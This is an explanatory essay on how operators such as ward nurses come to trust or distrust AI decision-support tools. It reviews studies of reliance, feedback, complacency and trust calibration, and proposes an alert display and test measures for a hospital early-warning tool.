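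In the United States, a 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned updates to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, also asks makers to explain how they will inform users about updates. With the update's date from such a notice, a hospital would know when to restart its record of the tool's performance. These plans cover software only if it counts as a medical device. Even a test that shows higher accuracy could miss new errors in cases where nurses had learned to trust the tool.

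The FDA is still gathering views on how to measure and manage the performance of medical AI after launch. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a shift from an early idea of approving adaptive algorithms through a special route towards oversight throughout a product's life. The FDA observes in its request that developers mostly evaluate medical AI with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how it will behave as conditions change. It asks hospitals and companies what they monitor, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA states that the request is for discussion only and proposes no change in policy.

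## When and how operators interpret the evidence

A nurse sees the evidence about the ward tool at different times. She may hear an accuracy figure in training, see a patient's readings when an alert appears, and learn the outcome a week later, if at all. She has different information each time, and a different amount of time to think about it.

| Moment | What the operator mostly goes by | What a heavy workload changes |
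|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Stated accuracy, training, colleagues' opinions, approval by managers or regulators | Documents stay unread, so reputation counts for more |
| During a case | The advice, its confidence score, the operator's own judgment, and whether they agree | Checks get shorter or stop, and the advice may get more weight |
| Just after an outcome | The result, if it reaches the operator | The operator has moved on to other cases and does not look it up |
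| After a visible failure | The failure, its apparent cause, colleagues' accounts of it | Nobody has time to look for the cause or count the successes |
| After long routine use | Habit and a general impression of past cases | Approving without checking saves time |

Researchers have tested time pressure mainly during a case, so the other entries in the last column are reasonable guesses.

### Before first use

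Many people trust an AI before they have any evidence about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When the assistant disagreed with a student in the first conversation, the student adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. The students had not yet seen how reliable the assistant was, and the researchers had warned them that it might make mistakes. Before these early conversations, the students were on average more than 90% confident in the answers that the assistant disputed.

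An accuracy figure can raise or lower this initial trust, but Yin and colleagues found that its effect can change once people see the tool at work. A colleague's opinion can also set the initial level of trust. *TIP* (2023) models how trust spreads in teams of people and robots. In the model, a person compares a colleague's trust in a robot with their own previous trust, then adjusts their own. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly and can express it as a single number. On the ward, a new nurse could not tell from a single number whether her colleague trusts the tool when it gives an alert, when it gives none, or both.

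### During a case

Once an AI gives advice, operators have to weigh it against their own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, weighed an AI's estimates against their own. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

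With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know only whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice to a wrong answer, slightly more than the 29 in which an expert who had been wrong followed right advice to a right answer.

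The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the expert was initially wrong or the AI was right. Among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share of judgments overturned was therefore higher than 7%. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, though, because experts may give a different estimate when they see an image again. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment cannot separate these changes from the ones the AI caused.

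To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far each final estimate was from the expert's first estimate and from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI's estimate|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The measure ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the advice, to 10%, would also score 0.5.

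Average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. In each condition, wrong advice overturned correct judgments in 19 of 280 estimates. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but this difference is only suggestive because each condition had just 19 such cases, and they varied. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it.

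Relying more on the AI when time is short can be sensible, because a ten-second limit made the experts' own estimates worse but their estimates with the AI only slightly worse. However, they could not limit the extra reliance to good advice. They gave the AI's inaccurate estimates less weight than its accurate ones but still moved towards both.

Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident when working alone, though the effect of confidence was small. Confidence when working with the AI was associated with greater reliance, but may not have caused it. Experts could have become confident because they found that their estimate was close to the AI's.

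The form of the advice also affects whether people accept it. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose, for each student, a question the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and had the assistant recommend the wrong answer. Students adopted the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation, which gave them more material to examine, but only 17% of the time when the assistant gave its answer in one line without reasons.

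### Just after an outcome

An outcome gives the operator a chance to update their trust. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

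The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the trust a person has before using the tool. Each success adds an amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds an amount *f* to *b*. If the tool is right with a constant probability *r*, the starting values eventually stop mattering and trust settles at:

*rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at *r*, the tool's reliability. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a tool that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 75%. The same weighting gives these results for the two wards:

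| Output | Share right | Settled trust if a failure counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| Silences on the first ward | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| A tool that is right nine times in ten | 90% | 75% |
| Alerts on the first ward | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| Alerts on the second ward | 7.5% | 2.6% |

Suppose a nurse on the first ward treats her trust as the chance that an alert is right. With a 10% threshold for acting, her trust would be just high enough for her to keep acting on alerts. If a failure counted four times as much as a success, her trust would settle at 9.5% and she would stop acting on alerts that are worth acting on.

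The model also predicts that early failures lower trust more than later ones. Suppose someone starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which is 80% trust, and that each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 3 to *b*. If the tool is wrong the first time, trust falls to 61.5%. After 100 cases, 90 of them right, trust is about 75%, and one more failure lowers it by less than 2 points. Returning to the previous level of trust takes 12 successes in a row after the early failure and 10 after the later one. Enough experience therefore outweighs first impressions, even though they change trust sharply at the start.

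Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people worked with four simulated drones. The drones warned of possible threats in the images they captured and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants also had to steer the drones and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

The model used each participant's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the others. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 points for two older models that Guo and Yang adapted to the same data. When the model received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 8.5 points, so its accuracy depends partly on continuing to ask people how much they trust the tool.

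In the fitted models, failures generally counted more than successes, as earlier studies also found, and people generally started with more trust than distrust. But it is hard to establish from this model how much more failures counted, because when someone rates cautiously throughout, the model may fit their low ratings by giving failures more weight.

People also differed in whether they followed the pattern, and Guo and Yang sorted them into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust as the model predicts and then settled, "oscillators" kept changing their ratings by large amounts, and "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. Four people reported almost no trust in nearly every trial, despite the tool's good record.

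The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants could see the drones' performance after every trial. On the ward, by contrast, an alert is not counted as wrong until a week has passed, and by then the nurse may have responded to several more. The model also assumes that the tool's reliability never changes.

### When no outcome arrives

Without outcomes, people may not learn from experience at all. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the assistant right or wrong in all of the first four conversations. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer:

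| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback trusted the reliable assistant more than the unreliable one. Those without feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The top two rows come from separate experiments, but the bottom two come from one experiment in which researchers randomly assigned who received feedback.

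In the experiment without feedback on unsure answers, students rated the unreliable assistant as wrong somewhat more often, 4.0 out of 7 instead of 3.0. They had noticed a difference, but followed its advice just as often.

Most of these students were young adults, they had only five conversations, and the assistant was trying to persuade them. An operator who uses a tool for years may find other clues to its reliability. But an assistant that is always wrong should be much easier to identify than a tool whose error rate has risen from 10% to 20%.

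One clue that operators do use is agreement. If a tool agrees with a nurse in cases where she feels sure of herself, she may conclude that it is also right in harder cases. This makes sense if she is usually right and her errors are unrelated to the tool's. For a question with two possible answers, the expected rate of agreement is:

agreement = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

Here *h* is the nurse's accuracy and *m* is the tool's. If she is right 80% of the time, she will agree with a 90% accurate tool in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate tool in 56%. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with each tool in half of cases, so she cannot judge a tool's accuracy from how often she agrees with it.

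Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them, even when agreement is misleading. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In the first 20 cases, earlier participants had felt confident and mostly given the same answer, but that answer was wrong in six. The researchers created three models that agreed with the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right on 14 of the 20, because for each majority error a model avoided, it made an error where the majority was right.

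In the next ten cases, which people found difficult, the three models gave identical advice. Participants whose model had agreed with them more in the first 20 cases followed this advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and thought their model was more accurate. Yet the model that agreed least was right in all six cases where most people were confidently wrong. It could have corrected errors people did not know they were making, so someone who knew where each model failed would have gained most from using it.

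Lu and Yin then repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was 50% or 80%, but not whether its advice in any particular case was right. The accuracy figure now affected how much participants relied on the model. It also reduced their dependence on agreement, which no longer had a clear effect.

In a third experiment, the effect of disagreement depended on how confident participants were when they agreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced their reliance on it if they agreed with it mostly in cases where they were confident, but made no difference if they agreed with it mostly in cases where they were unsure.

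Operators' agreement with a tool is a particularly poor guide to its reliability when the tool has learned from their past decisions. If a hospital trained a tool on its doctors' diagnoses, the tool could repeat their mistakes, and the doctors would take its agreement with them as a sign that both were right.

### Outcomes shaped by the operator's own choices

People may not learn how reliable advice is even when they get immediate feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians received incorrect AI advice along with evidence that contradicted it.

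Experiment 1 involved 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. The researchers told the physicians that an AI had labelled each patient as highly or less sensitive to the drug, with 30 patients in each group. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

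The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, so the correct rating was 50, the difference between the two rates. In Experiment 2, 118 other physicians rated a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Exp. 1, "highly sensitive" | Exp. 1, "less sensitive" | Exp. 2, "highly sensitive" | Exp. 2, "less sensitive" |
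|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

By following the labels, physicians in Experiment 1 produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. The whole difference came from the physicians' decisions about whom to treat, but anyone who compared these totals would think the labels were right.

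Following the labels also produced little evidence against them. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. There is roughly a 50% chance that none of three untreated patients would recover, in which case the drug would seem responsible for every recovery. This may help explain why the average rating for this group was too high. For the "less sensitive" group, physicians saw about 13 untreated patients, and the average rating was almost exactly right.

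The wrong labels would have harmed patients. If a physician had also treated those 13 patients labeled "less sensitive", about six or seven more of them would have recovered.

In Experiment 2, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did, so the total number of recoveries did not support the labels. But physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they would see about 16 of them recover after taking the drug, compared with about 8 in the other group. They apparently credited the drug with these recoveries, although untreated patients recovered at the same rate. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality.

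Physicians' treatment choices cannot fully explain the illusion that the drug worked. In the "less sensitive" group of Experiment 2, the average physician saw about 19 untreated patients, of whom about 13 recovered. This was good evidence that patients did not need the drug, but physicians still rated it 47.2 on average. Physicians in this group who treated more patients also rated the drug higher. Treating more patients may have strengthened the illusion, though physicians who already believed in the drug may have used it more.

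Similarly, a nurse who visits flagged patients more often will notice more problems among them, and may credit the tool with a difference that is partly due to her extra visits. Checking outcomes mainly after alerts also skews the statistics, making the tool seem to miss fewer patients than it does.

The experiments left out most of what a doctor normally uses. Physicians knew nothing about the patients' histories, had no experience with the disease, and could only give the drug or withhold it. The researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so following it at first was reasonable. The ratings physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes are harder to justify. The participants were also volunteers from an online survey platform who reported their own profession.

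The experiments also had no group that saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that physicians trust an AI's labels more than a colleague's. Physicians' attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug in Experiment 1, and in earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made similar mistakes when the labels were not explicitly from an AI. The physicians may have given too much weight to any official-looking label.

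### After a visible failure

Misses on the ward are rarer than false alarms but more dramatic. A nurse on duty for a fifth of the month's cases sees about 173 patients for whom the tool gives no alert, and on average two of them deteriorate. Even if the tool is working normally, she will see at least one miss in about six months out of seven. One miss is therefore weak evidence that the tool has become less reliable, but a nurse who has just watched a patient collapse will probably think it is stronger evidence than it is.

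The cause of a failure can matter more than the failure itself. If the tool missed a patient because a monitor had stopped sending data, the absence of an alert for any other patient on that monitor is also unreliable. If the patient's condition changed without any warning in the data, the failure is less informative about the other patients. A nurse with several patients waiting may remember that the tool failed but not why.

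People can judge how often a tool fails without understanding why. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback recognised that the unreliable assistant was often wrong. But they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. It was in fact following instructions to give wrong answers, and could have answered correctly with different instructions.

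After a tool fails, people may report trusting it less but continue to use it as before. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of AI advice, found that reported trust and reliance do not consistently fall together. Few of the reviewed studies measured what people did after the tool's performance declined, so the size of the gap between trust and reliance is uncertain. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had just seen the assistant fail four times still adopted its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own, so people may keep using a source they distrust if they have no better one.

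Asking people to correct a tool can also lower their opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who gave feedback to a system thought it was less accurate than other participants did, regardless of how its accuracy actually changed during the experiment. Perhaps giving feedback made them pay more attention to errors. A hospital that asks nurses to mark every false alarm may therefore collect better data about the tool but make the nurses trust it less.

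### After long routine use

Complacency means checking a tool less carefully because it has worked well for a long time. It can develop even if each decision to skip a check seems sensible. On the first ward, a nurse who examined every patient without an alert would examine about 86 patients for each one the tool had missed. After dozens of examinations that find nothing, she may reasonably feel her time is better spent elsewhere. But if she stops examining these patients, she loses a way to notice if the tool starts missing more of the patients it should flag.

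Guo and Yang's model suggests another reason why experienced operators might react too slowly. It gives old cases as much weight as new ones, so each new case changes an experienced operator's trust less. Suppose two people start with 80% trust and count failures three times as much as successes. One has used the tool for 100 cases and the other for 1,000, and it was right in 90% of them for both people, so both now have about 75% trust. The tool's reliability then falls to 70%. After another 100 cases, the less experienced person's trust has fallen to 58%, but the more experienced person's is still 71%. Both would eventually reach 44%. Guo and Yang did not test these predictions on a tool whose reliability changed.

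Evidence about experienced users in real work is scarce, but in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic published some data on how people used its programming tool, Claude Code. The tool can edit files and run commands as well as give advice. At the time, its default settings required users to approve each action, so they faced much the same choice as an operator who receives a recommendation. They could also let it act without asking and interrupt it if something seemed wrong.

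Users approved actions by hand less often as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for the whole session in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site that reported on Anthropic's data from early 2026. Among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the same data. jc-aiwiki also reports that users interrupted Claude Code more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

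The figures suggest that many experienced users had changed how they supervised the tool, watching it work and stepping in when necessary. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. This way of supervising could be a good use of their time, but only if they notice problems before the tool does any damage. The data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

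Trust is also only one possible reason for the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's account, acknowledges that users may have changed the default settings because they preferred more independence. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions. In that case, the most experienced users would trust it more than beginners even if nobody's trust had grown.

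Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can also become habitual. It notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly, because it was explaining why it had made a more automatic mode the default on several of its plans.

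An approval rate alone, like an override rate, does not measure how well people decide. Suppose 3% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who blocks all of these and nothing else will approve 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random, without reading them, will also approve 97%, including nearly all of the harmful ones.

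## What a support tool has to provide, and how to test it

A nurse who sees only "high risk" in an alert has to guess how often such alerts are right. A single percentage would help, but the nurse could not tell from the screen whether it came from another ward, from seven cases or from last year's software.

### Seven requirements

The nurse most needs to know how often the tool's alerts have been right in similar cases at her own hospital. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, and so is a figure from another hospital, where the condition may be more or less common.

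A support tool should show the number of cases next to the hit rate, because 2 correct alerts out of 7 and 40 out of 135 give almost the same percentage, but the second is much more certain.

The display should also show the number of cases whose outcome is known. Suppose 40 past alerts resembled this one, and staff found out what happened after 30 of them. If 12 of the 30 were right, the hit rate seems to be 40%. But the other ten could all have been wrong or all have been right, so the true hit rate for all 40 alerts is between 30% and 55%. Collecting more alerts will not narrow this range if a quarter of the outcomes always stay unknown.

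Every performance figure needs a date and a software version, because an update can halve a tool's hit rate while the old record still shows the higher rate. A nurse who sees that the record comes from an earlier version knows to check more alerts for a while.

The display should show how many deteriorating patients the tool misses as well as how many of its alerts are false. A nurse notices false alarms because she spends time on each one, but nothing draws her attention to a patient the tool has missed. The tool misses 10 of the 50 patients who deteriorate each month. If she knows only that 70% of its alerts are false, she may decide that it is over-cautious and that anyone it has not flagged must be safe.

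A hit rate applies only to cases like those it was measured on, so the tool should warn the nurse when a patient's data differ from those cases, especially if she could not see the difference herself, as with the image format in the kidney ultrasound trial. The warning should specify what is unusual so that she knows what to check.

The tool also has to collect outcomes and report them to the people who saw the alerts. Without feedback, people may keep following a tool that is always wrong, as students did in experiments by Jones and colleagues. The nurse should see results for the alerts she overrode as well as those she followed, because physicians in a study by Vinas and colleagues misjudged a drug after choosing for themselves whom to treat.

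### An example display

Suppose the hospital runs version 3.1 of the ward tool silently throughout September, waits a week for the last outcomes, and then switches it on. The trial produced 135 alerts with the same three confidence scores as before: 75 alerts scored 20%, 40 scored 50%, and 20 scored 90%. In October the tool raises an alert with a score of 50%. The screen could show this:

| On the screen | Why it is there |
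|---|---|
| High risk of death or intensive care within 7 days | The nurse knows which event the figures below refer to |
| Ward rule for this score: act now | The hospital has already compared the hit rate with its threshold |
| 16 of 40 similar alerts on this ward were right | One line gives the local hit rate and the number of cases |
| Likely range: 26% to 55% | The nurse can see how far chance could have moved the figure |
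| Outcome known for 40 of 40 | Missing outcomes could hide a much lower or higher rate |
| Version 3.1, silent trial, 1–30 September | After an update, the nurse can see that the record is out of date |
| Oxygen 87% (2 minutes ago), breathing rate 28 (5 minutes ago) | She can check the readings behind the alert |
| All readings received, none unusual | A specific warning replaces this line if something is wrong |
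| Not considered: confusion, pain, nursing notes | She may know something that the tool does not |
| No alert: 10 of 865 patients deteriorated | The absence of an alert does not make other patients safe |
| Buttons: acted, checked first, did not act, send me the outcome | The hospital learns what she did, and she learns what happened |

"Similar" here means that the alerts had the same confidence score, since narrower groups would contain too few cases.

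The figures come from the silent trial because, once the tool is live, successful treatment will make some correct alerts look false. The hospital should keep live results separate until a reviewer who has not seen the alerts has judged which treated patients needed treatment.

With a 10% threshold, acting is worthwhile across the whole range from 26% to 55%. For an alert with a score of 20%, the display would show 9 right out of 75, with a range of 6% to 21%. That range includes the threshold, so the ward rule would be to check first. If the nurse's examination is as informative as before and her errors are unrelated to the tool's, the chance that the alert is right rises from 12% to about 35% when she is worried and falls to about 3% when she is not.

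The display leaves out the tool's overall accuracy and its AUROC, since the nurse can't learn from either how often this kind of alert is right. It also leaves out the confidence score of 50%, because alerts with that score were right 40% of the time and seeing both percentages would confuse her. A regulator's approval mark or more assertive wording might persuade her to follow the alert without giving her any information about this patient. The share of colleagues who followed similar alerts would mostly reflect their workload and their own thresholds. A chart of how much each reading contributed to the score would not reveal a faulty sensor, so the display shows the readings themselves.

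Eleven lines are too many to read during a busy shift. The tool could show the first three with the alert, along with any warning about the readings, and show the rest when the operator taps for more. Nobody has tested this display, and its most prominent figure could do harm. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with a high similar-case figure.

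### When to show the evidence

At the start of a shift, nurses can read the version, the trial dates and the number of misses, because these do not change between alerts. It is harder to decide whether evidence about the case should accompany every alert.

People may stop noticing information that is always there. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020) in which people who relied too much on an AI continued to do so even though a reliability indicator was constantly on display. An additional signal prompting them to reconsider did help. Okamura and Yamada's method triggers this signal based on a count of how often a person has given the AI a task they should have done themselves, or done one they should have given the AI. The count does not include what those tasks were, although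 someone who has seen the AI fail at one task will probably expect it to fail at similar ones.

Fukuchi and Yamada built a system called Pred-RC that predicts the person's next choice from the history of their work with the AI. Before each task, it estimates how likely the person is to give the task to the AI if they see a cue, and how likely if they don't. The cue in their experiment was the AI's confidence score. Pred-RC compares both estimates with the AI's chance of success and shows the cue if:

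|reliance without cue − chance of success| − |reliance with cue − chance of success| > threshold

A higher threshold means fewer cues. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation requires this direction.) For one task, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would choose the AI if the cue was not shown, and a 65.7% chance if it was. The cue would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's chance of choosing it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant chose the AI, which was right.

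For each of 60 distorted images of letters and digits, participants decided whether to type the characters themselves or leave the task to the AI. The AI was trained on only two of the four kinds of image, so its accuracy varied by kind and averaged 50%. The researchers trained the prediction model on data from 151 people who saw cues at random, and it predicted their choices with about 82% accuracy. When cues appeared at random, people who saw fewer of them made worse choices, but the number of cues made little difference for another 52 people who worked with Pred-RC.

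This suggests that a few well-timed cues can replace many, but the evidence has weaknesses. The 151 people who supplied the training data also served as the comparison group, so assignment to the two conditions was not random. A choice counted as correct if the person used the AI when it would succeed or did the task themselves when it would fail. Yet people who did the task themselves were right 84.4% of the time, so many choices counted as incorrect did no harm. Pred-RC's predictions could also be badly wrong. One participant had just seen the AI fail three times in a row and had switched to working alone, but Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that they would choose the AI for the next image, with or without a cue. It therefore showed no cue, and the participant did a task that the AI would have got right.

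A ward would also need a different target from Pred-RC's, which is designed to bring a person's rate of reliance close to the AI's chance of success. If each alert has a 40% chance of being right, a nurse should act on all of them when the threshold for acting is 10% and none when it is 50%, rather than on 40% of them. A version for the ward should give a cue when it predicts that she will go against the threshold rule and that the cue would change her mind.

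Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose an indicator of which opinions to trust in each case. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, using information about each case, and learns from the rewards that follow. Here the information includes the details of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the decision they are about to make together. The algorithm estimates which answer will bring the highest reward, and the indicator marks an opinion as one to trust if it matches that answer.

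Henrique and Santos tested the indicator on data from three earlier experiments. In one of them, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in videos of the bowel with help from an AI. Accuracy, calculated from the paper's scores, was 80% for the endoscopists alone, 85% for the endoscopists with the AI, 87% for the AI alone, and 96% for the best of three bandit algorithms. Across the three datasets, Henrique and Santos report gains in reward of 10% to 38%, which appear from their tables to be gains over the AI alone. Compared with people using the AI, the gains in the main results range from 14% to 51%.

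Live use would probably bring smaller gains. No operator saw the indicator, so the gains were calculated as if people would always follow it. Each of the 504 videos appears about 17 times in the data, on average, so the algorithm may partly have learned the answers to particular videos, whereas every patient on the ward is new. A different algorithm was best on each dataset, and the best algorithm for one dataset did much worse than the AI alone on another. Henrique and Santos also acknowledge that the method assumes immediate feedback, while feedback on the ward takes a week. A nurse who saw the indicator would also have to judge how often it was right.

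### A system that estimates trust while it runs

*CRiDiT* describes a working system that subtracts trustworthiness from trust and responds whenever the difference exceeds the tolerance. The researchers built it into a chatbot and tried it with 15 people, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps.

At each step, the participant writes a prompt, reads the answer, accepts or rejects it, and gives four ratings. The decision to accept or reject makes up about 85% of the new evidence about the participant's trust, and the ratings make up the rest. For the machine's score, an observer marks events as good or bad and enters how serious they are. The observer can also make the chatbot give a flawed answer or fix one. Participants did not know about the observer's role. The machine's score is therefore a researcher's judgment and does not measure how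 often the chatbot was right.

If the participant's trust seems too high, the screen shows a request to check the output carefully. If trust seems too low, it shows a message that the system generally performs well. The observer can also have the chatbot add an explanation or a correction.

The system departed from its own design requirements in three ways, and the most serious was in its starting values. The machine's score began at 0.925, the language model's result on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The participants' trust, calculated from a questionnaire, began at an average of 0.658. The allowed gap between the two was only 0.06 to 0.08, so the system found under-trust at the start of all 15 sessions, before the chatbot had answered any questions.

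Starting from the tool's 89.5% accuracy would be the same mistake on the ward. A nurse who correctly expected 29.6% of alerts to be right would seem to trust the tool about 60 percentage points too little, and the screen would prompt her to trust it more. *CRiDiT* recommends starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or giving no verdict until there is enough evidence.

The tolerances did not work as intended either. The researchers set the smallest one for the legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, so that the system would intervene there most readily. But the gaps between the two estimates were smaller in the legal sessions, and the system called for a response in 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. Across all three, it called for a response in 103 of 144 steps, and people are likely to ignore a warning that appears so often.

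The third departure concerned the response to over-trust. The design called for explanations, but those that only added background narrowed the gap between the person's trust and the machine's score in 1 of 4 steps, while corrections narrowed it in all 6. This is partly because a correction counts as good evidence about the machine, which raises its score and can close the gap even if the person trusts the chatbot as much as before. A correction deals with one bad answer but does not help the person recognise the next one.

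The standing warning had little visible effect. When it appeared alone during over-trust, the participant's estimated trust did not change in 21 of 26 steps. Timing also accounted for some of the measured over-trust. In one legal session, the observer recorded a flaw before the participant had seen the answer, so the machine's score fell to 0.492 while the participant's trust was still 0.876. The participant's trust fell to 0.650 at the next step.

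The logs cannot establish which response works best, because the study had only 15 participants and a researcher chose when to intervene. They do show that a single difference is ambiguous, because a gap of 0.3 could mean that the person is too trusting, that the chatbot has become worse, or that the two scales don't match. *CRiDiT* therefore proposes that the next version keep the evidence behind each estimate. The example ward display avoids the problem by showing the nurse the evidence without estimating her trust.

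### Measuring reliance in a test

A hospital could test the display on records of past patients whose outcomes it knows. For each patient, a nurse first judges alone whether the patient will deteriorate, then sees the tool's advice and gives a final answer. Half of the nurses, chosen at random, see a plain alert and the other half see the new display.

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for tests of this kind. One is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. The other is the share of right first answers that they keep despite wrong advice. Suppose nurses with the new display judge 200 patients:

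| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 200 | 162 |

The nurses corrected 30 of 40 wrong first answers (75%) when the advice was right, and kept 12 of 20 right first answers (60%) when the advice was wrong. A test needs both figures, because someone who always follows the advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%, because it is based on only 20 cases.

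The totals are a further check. The nurses alone were right in 140 cases (70%), the tool alone in 160 (80%), and the nurses with the tool in 162 (81%). With the tool, the nurses did only one percentage point better than if they had always followed it, even with scores of 75% and 60%.

The agreement rate would not show how well they chose. Their final answers matched the advice in 178 of 200 cases (89%), including 140 where they agreed from the start and 38 where they switched to the tool's answer. Another group might also switch 38 times, 20 times after right advice and 18 times after wrong advice. Its agreement rate would also be 89%, but it would have corrected only 50% of its wrong answers after right advice and kept only 10% of its right answers after wrong advice. It would be right in 142 cases instead of 162.

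Questionnaires have a similar weakness, because both groups might give the tool the same rating. Before the *CRiDiT* sessions, participants rated their general willingness to trust the chatbot at 5.0 out of 7, but we can't tell from that rating which answers they would accept. Ratings can still help explain a result, for example if nurses ignore the display because they find it confusing.

Asking nurses for a first answer may make them think harder than they would on a normal shift. To help estimate the size of this effect, the hospital could add a group that sees the advice immediately and compare its overall accuracy with that of the other groups. It could not calculate Schemmer and colleagues' measures for this group, because they require first answers.

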